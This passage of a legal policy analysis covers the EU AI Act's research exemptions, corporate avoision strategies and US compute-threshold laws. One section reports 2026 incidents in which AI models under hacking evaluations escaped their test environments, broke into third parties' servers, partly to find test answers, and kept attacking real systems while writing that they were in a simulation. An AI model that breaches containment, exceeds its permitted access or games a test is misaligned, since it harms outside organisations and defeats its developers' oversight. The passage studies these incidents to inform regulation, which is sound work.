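Wernick and Meding suggest three readings of the existing law that would help scientists. The first relies on the difference between a model and a system. The high-risk duties apply to systems, so the student could avoid them by posting his model's weights without the web page that lets visitors upload CVs. But the boundary is unclear, and putting the weights on some hosting sites might turn them into a system. This reading also does little to protect job applicants, since a programmer can build a simple web page around the weights in an afternoon.

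He could instead state that the program is intended only for scientific research. A recruitment agency that used it to hire people would then have changed the program's intended purpose and taken on the provider's duties. Wernick and Meding propose labelling such releases "pre-compliant research publications", but accept that a label wouldn't be enough for a system with obvious risks.

A licence could also forbid certain uses, but it is uncertain how far this would protect the student from liability. Restricting a general-purpose model to research would also disqualify it as open-source under the Act, so it would lose the lighter treatment that open-source models receive.

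None of these readings gives a university's lawyers much certainty, so Wernick and Meding want the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation. They want the EU to explain when academic publishing triggers duties, how a model differs from a system, and whether disclaimers work. They think scientists who have to comply should get the same concessions as small companies, such as simpler documentation, but that companies should not be able to use the new rules to avoid their own duties.

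The Commission acknowledged in late 2025 that scientists needed guidelines on the research exemptions, mainly because of medical AI. The July 2026 amendment changed the list of guidelines the Commission must write but didn't add any on research.

### No measured chilling effect so far

Wernick and Meding warn that cautious scientists may stop publishing, but they don't count any who have. They estimate a better than even chance that the Act will influence research, based on what happened after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. Studies found that the GDPR made it harder to share data for cancer and other biomedical research.

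The comparison is reasonable, but it is not a measurement. Sharing patients' data is central to what the GDPR regulates, while posting academic code is peripheral to the AI Act. One of the studies they cite found that only about a sixth of doctors at an Irish teaching hospital were "very familiar" with the GDPR. They take this to show that awareness of a law builds slowly. It also suggests that a chilling effect may come late, because a rule can't deter people who don't know about it.

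So far the evidence shows only a limited legal risk. No court has ruled on the question, the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, and Wernick and Meding themselves consider research organisations an unlikely priority for enforcement. The first effect may come from university legal departments, which can stop a release without a regulator's involvement. ICML's ethics rules already require authors to comply with the Act.

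A researcher could measure the effect fairly easily by counting how many papers on recruitment, education or credit scoring were published with code before and after December 2027, and comparing European authors with others. Papers on subjects outside Annex III could serve as a control.

### How companies might exploit the categories

A company may hope to widen the exemption that a student may have reason to fear is too narrow. Yew and colleagues describe forms that avoision of the AI Act might take. They count a strategy as avoision only if it is lawful, contrary to the Act's aims and cheaper than complying.

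They sort these strategies into three groups: trying to stay outside the Act altogether, claiming one of its exemptions, and moving a system into a category with lighter duties. The first group includes the "human veneer", where a company adds a person to review the program's output and then argues that the program only gives advice, has no real autonomy and so isn't an AI system. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so the applicants may be no better off.

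The veneer probably wouldn't work for the ranking tool, because the Act's definition of an AI system lists "recommendations" among its outputs, and a ranked list of applicants is a recommendation. A company might do better with the third group of strategies, using its human reviewer to argue that the program has too little influence on the decision to pose a significant risk.

For the second group, Yew and colleagues suggest that companies could exploit the exemptions for open-source and research releases while keeping important details secret. For example, a recruitment company could pay a university to develop the ranking tool, let the university claim the research exemption, and download the result. This resembles the data laundering that LAION's critics describe, but it would be less useful under the AI Act, because a company that offers the tool under its own name or uses it to hire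 people has its own duties, whoever developed it. The company would still avoid some of the cost and scrutiny of development.

All these strategies are hypotheses. Yew and colleagues write that there is little documentation so far of companies using them under the AI Act, and they rely mostly on analogies from other laws. For example, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to obtain similar crops that didn't count as genetically modified.

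In one of their examples, however, American courts that have allowed an experimental-use defence against patent claims rejected it from several defendants who were trying to raise their revenue. Courts can therefore recognise when a research label is misleading, although in the whaling case this took almost four years. The analogies show that companies respond to legal categories, but they can't show how often companies will do so under the AI Act or which strategies courts will accept.

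### Systems offered for every purpose

A provider could try to avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties simply by not naming a high-risk use. For example, a company can sell a chatbot as an assistant for any task without mentioning recruitment, even though customers can paste in 50 CVs and ask for a ranking. If intended purpose covered only the uses that a provider names, the chatbot would avoid the duties that a specialised CV-ranking tool has to meet.

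The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close this gap. If a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, making the system high-risk. This applies especially where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

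To exclude a use, the provider must describe the limits clearly and consistently in its instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough. If a chatbot's terms forbid recruitment but a video on the company's website shows a manager using it to rank applicants, the chatbot is high-risk. The FDA similarly compares the research label on a laboratory product with what the sales staff do.

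Under the draft, a provider of a general-purpose assistant has to rule out the high-risk uses it doesn't want to be responsible for. Smith (2026) observes in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that some people had expected the opposite, that a provider would have no high-risk duties if it didn't name a high-risk use.

It also brings a purpose-based rule closer to a capability-based one. A chatbot that can't read documents would hardly be used for recruitment, but the more a general system can do, the more high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. The provider of a very capable assistant would have to exclude a long list of uses or accept the duties for high-risk systems.

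The legal basis for the Commission's position is open to challenge. Article 3(12) refers to the use "as specified" by the provider, and a provider that says nothing about a use has arguably not specified it. The Act also separates intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a distinction that matters less if foreseeable uses count as intended ones. In the Commission's favour, a company that advertises an assistant for any task has implicitly included recruitment.

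The European Commission published the draft guidelines for comment on 19 May 2026. The text states that it is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even so, Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects national authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version is known as of early December.

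The same reasoning limits the research label that Wernick and Meding recommend. If the student labels the page "for research only" but adds a demonstration that invites employers to try their own CVs, the label probably fails. He would need to keep the paper, the instructions and the demonstration consistent. If a student instead posts a general assistant with no statement of purpose, the draft could make it high-risk by default, provided that posting it counts as placing it on the market.

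The obvious response for companies is to exclude recruitment everywhere and keep selling the same chatbot. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. If the café owner uses the chatbot to choose a waiter anyway, he could become responsible for the risk management and technical documentation of a system he didn't build and can't inspect. The Commission is still preparing guidelines on when this happens.

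The chatbot's original provider would normally have to help the café owner by handing over documentation and explaining the system's known faults. Under Article 25, it doesn't have to if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The statement that keeps the chatbot out of the high-risk category therefore also lets the provider refuse to help. The provider knows far more about the chatbot than the café owner does, and could block many requests to rank applicants if the law required it to.

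## The 2026 AI test incidents and the exemption for research and testing

The café owner's chatbot was already on the market. In summer 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its competitor Anthropic disclosed that models they were only testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts work done before release, but lawyers disagree about whether the exemption still applies when a test affects computers outside the laboratory.

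### Tests that reached other people's computers

Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack, partly to decide which safeguards the models would need before customers used them. The models worked as agents, meaning they could run programs and take many steps without a person approving each one. The companies intended the models to attack only practice targets.

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company didn't intend to release. OpenAI's technical report gave this model the "broadest confirmed role in the incident", according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI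 didn't connect it to its own tests until 20 July.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. In September Anthropic added a fourth, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. In all four cases a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet.

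| Model under test | What it reached |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's unreleased research model, with a smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol | Dozens of Hugging Face servers, some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its malicious software, and a database belonging to a security company |
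| Anthropic's unreleased research model | One company's online application |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties |

The companies were running these models for genuine tests, not for customers. Both had reduced or removed the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, which made the models more dangerous. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. If so, a paying customer who gave Claude the same task would have posed less risk than the company's own testers. In the drone and laboratory cases, purpose was a poor guide to harm, but here the exempt use, testing, was more dangerous than commercial use.

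### Is an escape a real-world test?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development until the provider places the system or model on the market or puts it into service, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. A company that tries out a CV-ranking tool on real applicants therefore can't avoid the Act by calling the trial an experiment.

The law is less clear when a model leaves a supposedly closed environment, as MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported in September. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. This definition depends on what the tester intends, so it fits accidents poorly. OpenAI's models did end up outside the laboratory when they broke into Hugging Face,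 but OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, and the break-in did not serve to check whether the models complied with European law.

The Anthropic incidents fit it somewhat better. The test machines had live internet access all along, so conditions were real even though the company thought they were simulated. A regulator would call these real-world tests if it went by the network connection, but not if it went by the test plan.

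Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a fifth case involving Claude, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, intentionally gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online. This case comes closest to real-world testing, although the institute was presumably not checking compliance with EU law.

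Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, told MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. His reading fits the Act's aim of protecting people, but he still has to reconcile it with the Act's definition.

Even if he is right, the companies would lose only the exemption, and the Commission would still have to name a duty they had broken. The Act's detailed rules for real-world tests, which include getting a test plan approved and obtaining participants' consent, apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment. The duties to assess and reduce serious risks suit these incidents better, but they fall on providers of the most capable general-purpose models and mostly begin when the provider places a model on the market.

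### When a company uses its own model

A company may use a model extensively in-house without making it available to anyone outside, which is called internal deployment. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. He also cites an estimate that the best internal models are about two months ahead of public ones on average. If the exemption for testing lasts until a company offers a model to outsiders, it never ends for a model that the company keeps to itself.

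Pistillo argues that the exemption can end earlier. A provider's own use of a system in the EU can count as putting it into service, and the Act's definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish between the provider's staff and outside users. A company that gave an unreleased coding agent to employees in its Dublin office would therefore have put the agent into service.

This argument works for AI systems but not directly for general-purpose models, because the Act refers only to placing such models on the market. Pistillo fills this gap with Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Most useful internal work needs such a system, since model weights can't open files or run commands by themselves.

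A shorter argument is that using a model internally counts as placing it on the market. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, which include use "for internal processes" as well as sale through an app or a cloud service. Pistillo considers this reading possible but doubts it, because it stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" and leaves little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

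Companies can also cite Recital 97. Under it, the duties for models don't apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Another law firm, Weil, concludes that a model used only internally is generally outside the Act if it meets both conditions. The recital also excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release, with no condition about people's rights.

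The companies could have trouble meeting either condition. Opus 4.7 downloaded another company's user data, which arguably affected people's rights, though Anthropic could answer that the theft was an accident and not part of any internal process. It is also hard to call a model inessential to a company's products if it helps build the next model, and Pistillo notes that Anthropic already uses Claude models to develop new ones.

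He adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be strange, because the Act would still cover a narrow, fairly weak AI system that a company uses in-house, but not the company's most capable model. Andrš also warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts AI they keep in-house. She considers the question especially important if AI systems start to create new versions of themselves, because that work would often happen inside the company.

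These arguments don't settle whether the exemption covered what happened in July. Pistillo thinks Article 2(8) exempts work done before a model's first internal use, although he finds it unclear which activities qualify. The exemption would probably hold if OpenAI had only trained and evaluated its research model by then, but on his reading it would have ended if employees in Europe were already using the model for everyday work. OpenAI's description of an "internal-only research model" fits both possibilities.

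The Act is also harder to apply because both companies are American. It also covers foreign providers if people use their systems' output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs a model abroad and sends the results to its European staff. A model that attacks a European server produces output there in some sense, but it would be odd to say that anyone in Europe had used that output.

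The Commission may have a stronger case over models that the companies sell, because Article 2(8) does not exempt a model once it is on the market. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, providers should also assess serious risks throughout "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. The Commission could therefore ask whether OpenAI's risk assessment for GPT-5.6 Sol had considered an escape during testing. OpenAI might then have to answer for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the smaller part, but not for the model that did most of the damage.

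An exemption from the AI Act wouldn't free the companies from other laws, but hacking offences usually require intent, and neither company meant to attack anyone.

### What the Commission has done

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, three days after Anthropic's first report. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people and that the Commission reserved the right to interview companies' staff during investigations. A confidential channel for whistleblowers had also opened. Outsiders would otherwise have little chance of learning about a failed test. The first two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its own January incident.

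Later in August the Commission sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. In early September the Commission told MLex that it was in contact with the companies involved and was working with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It said that internal use, including tests like these, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately.

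Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain how it interprets the exemption. If the exemption covers models that escape from tests, he thinks the EU should amend the Act, because the risk arises with "technological availability" rather than with a public launch. His reasoning supports regulating by capability, since a model becomes capable before anyone decides what to use it for.

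Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, doubts that the AI Office could do much. He told MLex that it can't restrict models on the European market and can at most impose fines. The Act gives the Commission more power than that, because it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and fine one that refuses. But he is right that the available measures fit this problem poorly, since a model that was never on the market can't be withdrawn from it.

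The European Commission says it convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on AI on 9 October to discuss models escaping control. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary of that report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

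On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. Its sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not announced a formal investigation by 6 December.

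A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the companies may object to fines for events that happened before the Commission could impose any.

### American laws that mention internal use or testing

California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the largest models, avoids much of the European argument over whether a company has put a model into service or placed it on a market. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

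The word "use" still leaves some doubt about whether tests are covered. SB 53 might also have required little of OpenAI in the Hugging Face case. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, but stolen credentials don't meet that condition. It must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Deception in a test designed to elicit it is exempt. OpenAI was testing for hacking, so that exemption might not have applied, but its models' conduct probably didn't meet the other conditions for reporting.

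The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, has a much wider gap. Two members of the House introduced it on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. It would also require them to report certain serious events, but only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The break-in began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have required it to report the event the sponsors cited. The draft predates OpenAI's disclosure by eight days, which may explain the mismatch.

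### What a testing exemption would need to say

An exemption that deals with such events needs a condition beyond the tester's intent. It could require that the system be able to act only on computers the tester controls or has permission to use, which would be the AI equivalent of the "controlled conditions" in REACH.

The tester would have to check those conditions rather than assume them. Anthropic believed that Claude had no internet access and told Claude so. The law could require that someone try to get through the barriers before a test begins, and that the company monitor the test and be able to stop it.

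Instructions to the model shouldn't count as a barrier. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. When Anthropic replayed parts of the test with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

The exemption should also end when the tester learns of a breach, even if there is no known victim. One of OpenAI's teams noticed that an agent had forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed after repairs. Under this stricter rule, the company would have had to stop the affected tests in May and report what the team had seen. American policy on gain-of-function research already imposes a comparable duty on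 scientists.

The law would have to specify the consequences of losing the exemption, such as a duty to warn the victims, preserve the records and give the regulator access to those records. It should also treat a test as real-world whenever the system can reach outsiders, regardless of the test plan. Deliberate tests on the live internet could still go ahead with the regulator's approval and within agreed limits.

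Internal deployment needs its own rule, because a company can call a model experimental for years. The exemption could end when employees start using the model for ordinary work or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. A period of a few months would suit AI better than the five years in REACH.

Hacking tests reveal dangerous abilities before release, and companies may run fewer of them if these conditions make each test much more expensive. They may also search less thoroughly for past failures. Anthropic found its four incidents through a search that no law required, so a company that reports promptly should face a lower penalty than one that waits for its victims to complain.

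A doctoral student should not need round-the-clock monitoring to test a small model that can barely write a working program. The stricter conditions could apply only to models above a certain level of hacking ability, which would make the exemption a hybrid rule, based on both purpose and capability. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its escaped agents soon, so these conditions could before long apply to university laboratories too.

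## Frontier AI laws based on computing power and company size

An exemption limited to models with little hacking ability works only if someone can measure that ability. Most frontier AI laws instead rely on training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts. Laws in California, New York and Illinois also take the company's revenue into account.

Frontier AI laws are the main alternative to regulating by purpose, but they are still fairly uncommon. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most powerful models. Prohibitions there address the use of an AI system nearly four times as often as its capabilities.

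### Estimating training compute

Of the roughly six operations that training takes per parameter for each token, about two, a multiplication and an addition, go into predicting the token, and about four into working out how to adjust the parameters. A developer can therefore estimate the total from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 63% of 10^25, the level above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and about 6% of 10^26, the threshold in the three state laws. A model with the same number of parameters would reach the EU threshold at about 24 trillion tokens and the state threshold at about 240 trillion.

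PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports worked examples that the European Commission published in July 2025. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, as the formula predicts. Another example uses hardware time to calculate that 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This implies about 490 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly half the advertised peak. An inspector would therefore need to know how busy the chips were as well as how long they ran.

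At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 57 million chip-hours. A hobbyist with a single H100 would need about 6,500 years, and renting enough chips at an assumed $2 an hour would cost about $114 million. The threshold therefore excludes hobbyists and nearly all universities without anyone having to ask why they train models. It is also harder to evade by lying than a rule based on purpose, because any developer can call a project research, but computing on that scale leaves contracts, cloud bills and a large electricity bill.

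Outsiders have less information. In *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, the research group Epoch AI lists models that it believes exceed the European threshold. It puts Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but labels the estimate as low-precision because it is based on benchmark scores. If the true figure were half as large, the model would fall below the threshold. It would also be circular for a regulator to rely on this estimate, because the law uses compute as a proxy for capability and Epoch AI estimated compute from capability.

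The EU treats its compute threshold as a presumption that a company can contest, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters and the size of the dataset, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations* explains. The definitions in the three American laws allow no exceptions in either direction. A developer that trains 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens uses 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and has no duties under any of these laws. With 42 trillion tokens it becomes a frontier developer, although 5% more text would hardly make the model much more dangerous.

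### Who the three state laws cover

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which was rather different from SB 53, in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the three laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states.

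| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates, in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
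| Exception for universities | None | Academic research on AI models at accredited institutions in the state | None |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, and forbids misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and regularly tell the state about risks from using their models internally. According to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI laws, legislators divided the duties this way because they wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

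The laws leave out businesses that only use, host or build on other people's models, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The café owner who asks a chatbot to choose a waiter would have no duties under them. They also leave out some well-known developers. Schwab and colleagues use outside estimates to place the general-purpose models of France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below 10^26.

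New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement with their names, addresses and owners. Neither statute requires the statement to include training compute, though the regulators may ask for more information. A company just under the threshold doesn't have to file, so a regulator must first find a reason to suspect it before checking whether it is really under. Illinois's audits won't help, because only companies that already count as large have to hire auditors.

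### Where purpose comes back

New York's exemption for universities depends on purpose. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are engaging in academic research on AI models, but it doesn't define academic research. If a university trained a frontier model to study how it reasons and then licensed the same model to a bank, it would presumably keep the exemption for the study but not for the licensing.

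Publishing the model for free would be a harder case. The university could argue that publication was part of its research, as LAION successfully did in Hamburg. A company that then built a product on the model would have no duties as a frontier developer either, because somebody else had trained it. A very capable model could reach customers without anyone having to write the transparency report. Few universities could afford to train such a model soon, because a single training run costs more than $100 million.

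The RAISE Act also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share a computing centre. This part of the exception has no research condition, so it depends on who runs the model.

In California and Illinois, a university that trained such a model would be covered like any other developer, but the revenue test would produce odd results. Northwestern University takes in far more than $500 million a year, so training one frontier model would make it a large developer, subject to the same audits as OpenAI. The University of Illinois might not be covered at all, because it is a state institution and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a person as an individual, a business or another "nongovernmental" organisation.

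Purpose also affects what counts as a release. In California and New York, a developer doesn't "deploy" a model when it gives outsiders access for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating it. Illinois adds research to those purposes. The exception is useful because outside testers can examine a model before the public gets it. But "primary purpose" is looser than the "sole purpose" in the EU's research exemption, and the developer is the first to judge whether the access qualifies. It could give early access to a thousand companies it calls research partners and publish nothing until the official launch, even if some of them were already using the model in their ordinary work.

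The exception delays the transparency report, but developers must still report critical safety incidents, and large developers must still have a framework. A developer therefore gains less by falsely claiming a research purpose than it would under a law that exempts research entirely.

### Capable models below the threshold

The easiest way to get a capable model under a compute threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model generates 1 trillion tokens of answers, and an 8-billion-parameter student is trained on them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the large model uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the student takes another 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The total is less than 1% of the American threshold, although the student may have much of the capability that made the large model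 useful or dangerous.

The version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 also covered developers that spent at least $5 million on distilling a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version dropped that clause, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. All three laws count fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model, but a student model trained from scratch on another model's answers probably isn't a modification of that model. The EU's guidelines, by contrast, count the original model's compute towards a distilled version.

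These laws also mostly don't cover fine-tuning someone else's model. The EU's guidelines suggest treating a company as a provider if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, the threshold would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so hardly any company that fine-tunes a model would count as a provider.

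Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 a little over two years from now. At the fast rate, that drop would take about seven months. The range is too wide to determine how often legislators should revise a threshold, but even the slow rate would make a fixed number outdated within a few years.

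From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, considering whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The department can recommend changes to the legislature but cannot make them itself. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

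In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest available, on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3's training, a third of the European threshold and about 3% of the American one. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 was small by comparison, so R1 stayed below both thresholds.

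That extra training was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the computer rewards the good ones. It teaches the model to work through a problem at length, so some of the model's ability comes from computation after training. The 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If it makes 100 attempts of 20,000 tokens each and a program picks the best, it uses 2,000 times as much, but its training compute is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in both cases.

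*Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that none imposed duties based on computation at the time of use. In its example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design takes perhaps only 10^24 in another that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including computation at the time of use in any measure of a model's performance. But the total across all users would rise with a model's popularity, so a weak chatbot with 100 million users would soon look more dangerous than a strong model with ten users. A limit on computation per task would make more sense, though only the operator could observe it.

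A regulator can't assume that a newer or better model took more compute to train. GPT-5 took less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on improving the model after its initial training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Compute still matters, however, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more again.

### Regulating the company instead

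Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger based on spending rather than on any model. In their sample text, the law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and note that a law could count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a model threshold. The state laws also use a company-based test, revenue, but apply it only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold.

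Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because nothing the manufacturer does later makes a pill riskier once it has left the factory, but financial regulators supervise the institution because a bank's failure can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. An AI developer might have one model that can act skilfully on its own but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker model that does know about them. Each could be fairly safe alone, and regulators who examined the models separately might miss the danger of combining them.

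Regulating the company also requires fewer definitions. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a law that requires a report for each "new" model has to define when a changed model counts as new. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and also before taking a particularly risky step. The regulator would also face fewer questions about how to count compute, such as whether to include failed training runs or the generation of artificial training data.

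The figures for GPT-5 support this proposal. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A rule based on the final training run would have measured a decline from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, while the $1 billion trigger would have covered OpenAI in both years.

Companies could try to avoid regulation by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the manoeuvre would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier. The three state laws take a similar approach by including affiliates' revenue in a company's total. This works less well for a start-up that depends on a large investor's money and computers but isn't controlled by that investor.

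Purpose also matters when counting a company's spending. Under the sample text, spending counts only if its "express or foreseeable aim" is a model with broad, roughly human-level abilities. A company could argue that $300 million should be excluded because it went on a narrow tool for designing chips. The word "foreseeable" helps because a regulator could consider what the work was likely to produce, without having to accept the company's description. Auditors would still have to judge the aims of individual projects, much as the European Chemicals Agency has to judge what counts as product research.

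A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer. They suggest that strict limits on possessing and using powerful models might then become necessary, but they worry about personal liberty and doubt that such limits would work without close cooperation between countries. They would also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They argue that even then, the biggest developers would need rules of their own. This is reasonable, but it means their proposal covers only frontier developers and leaves other companies to some other law.

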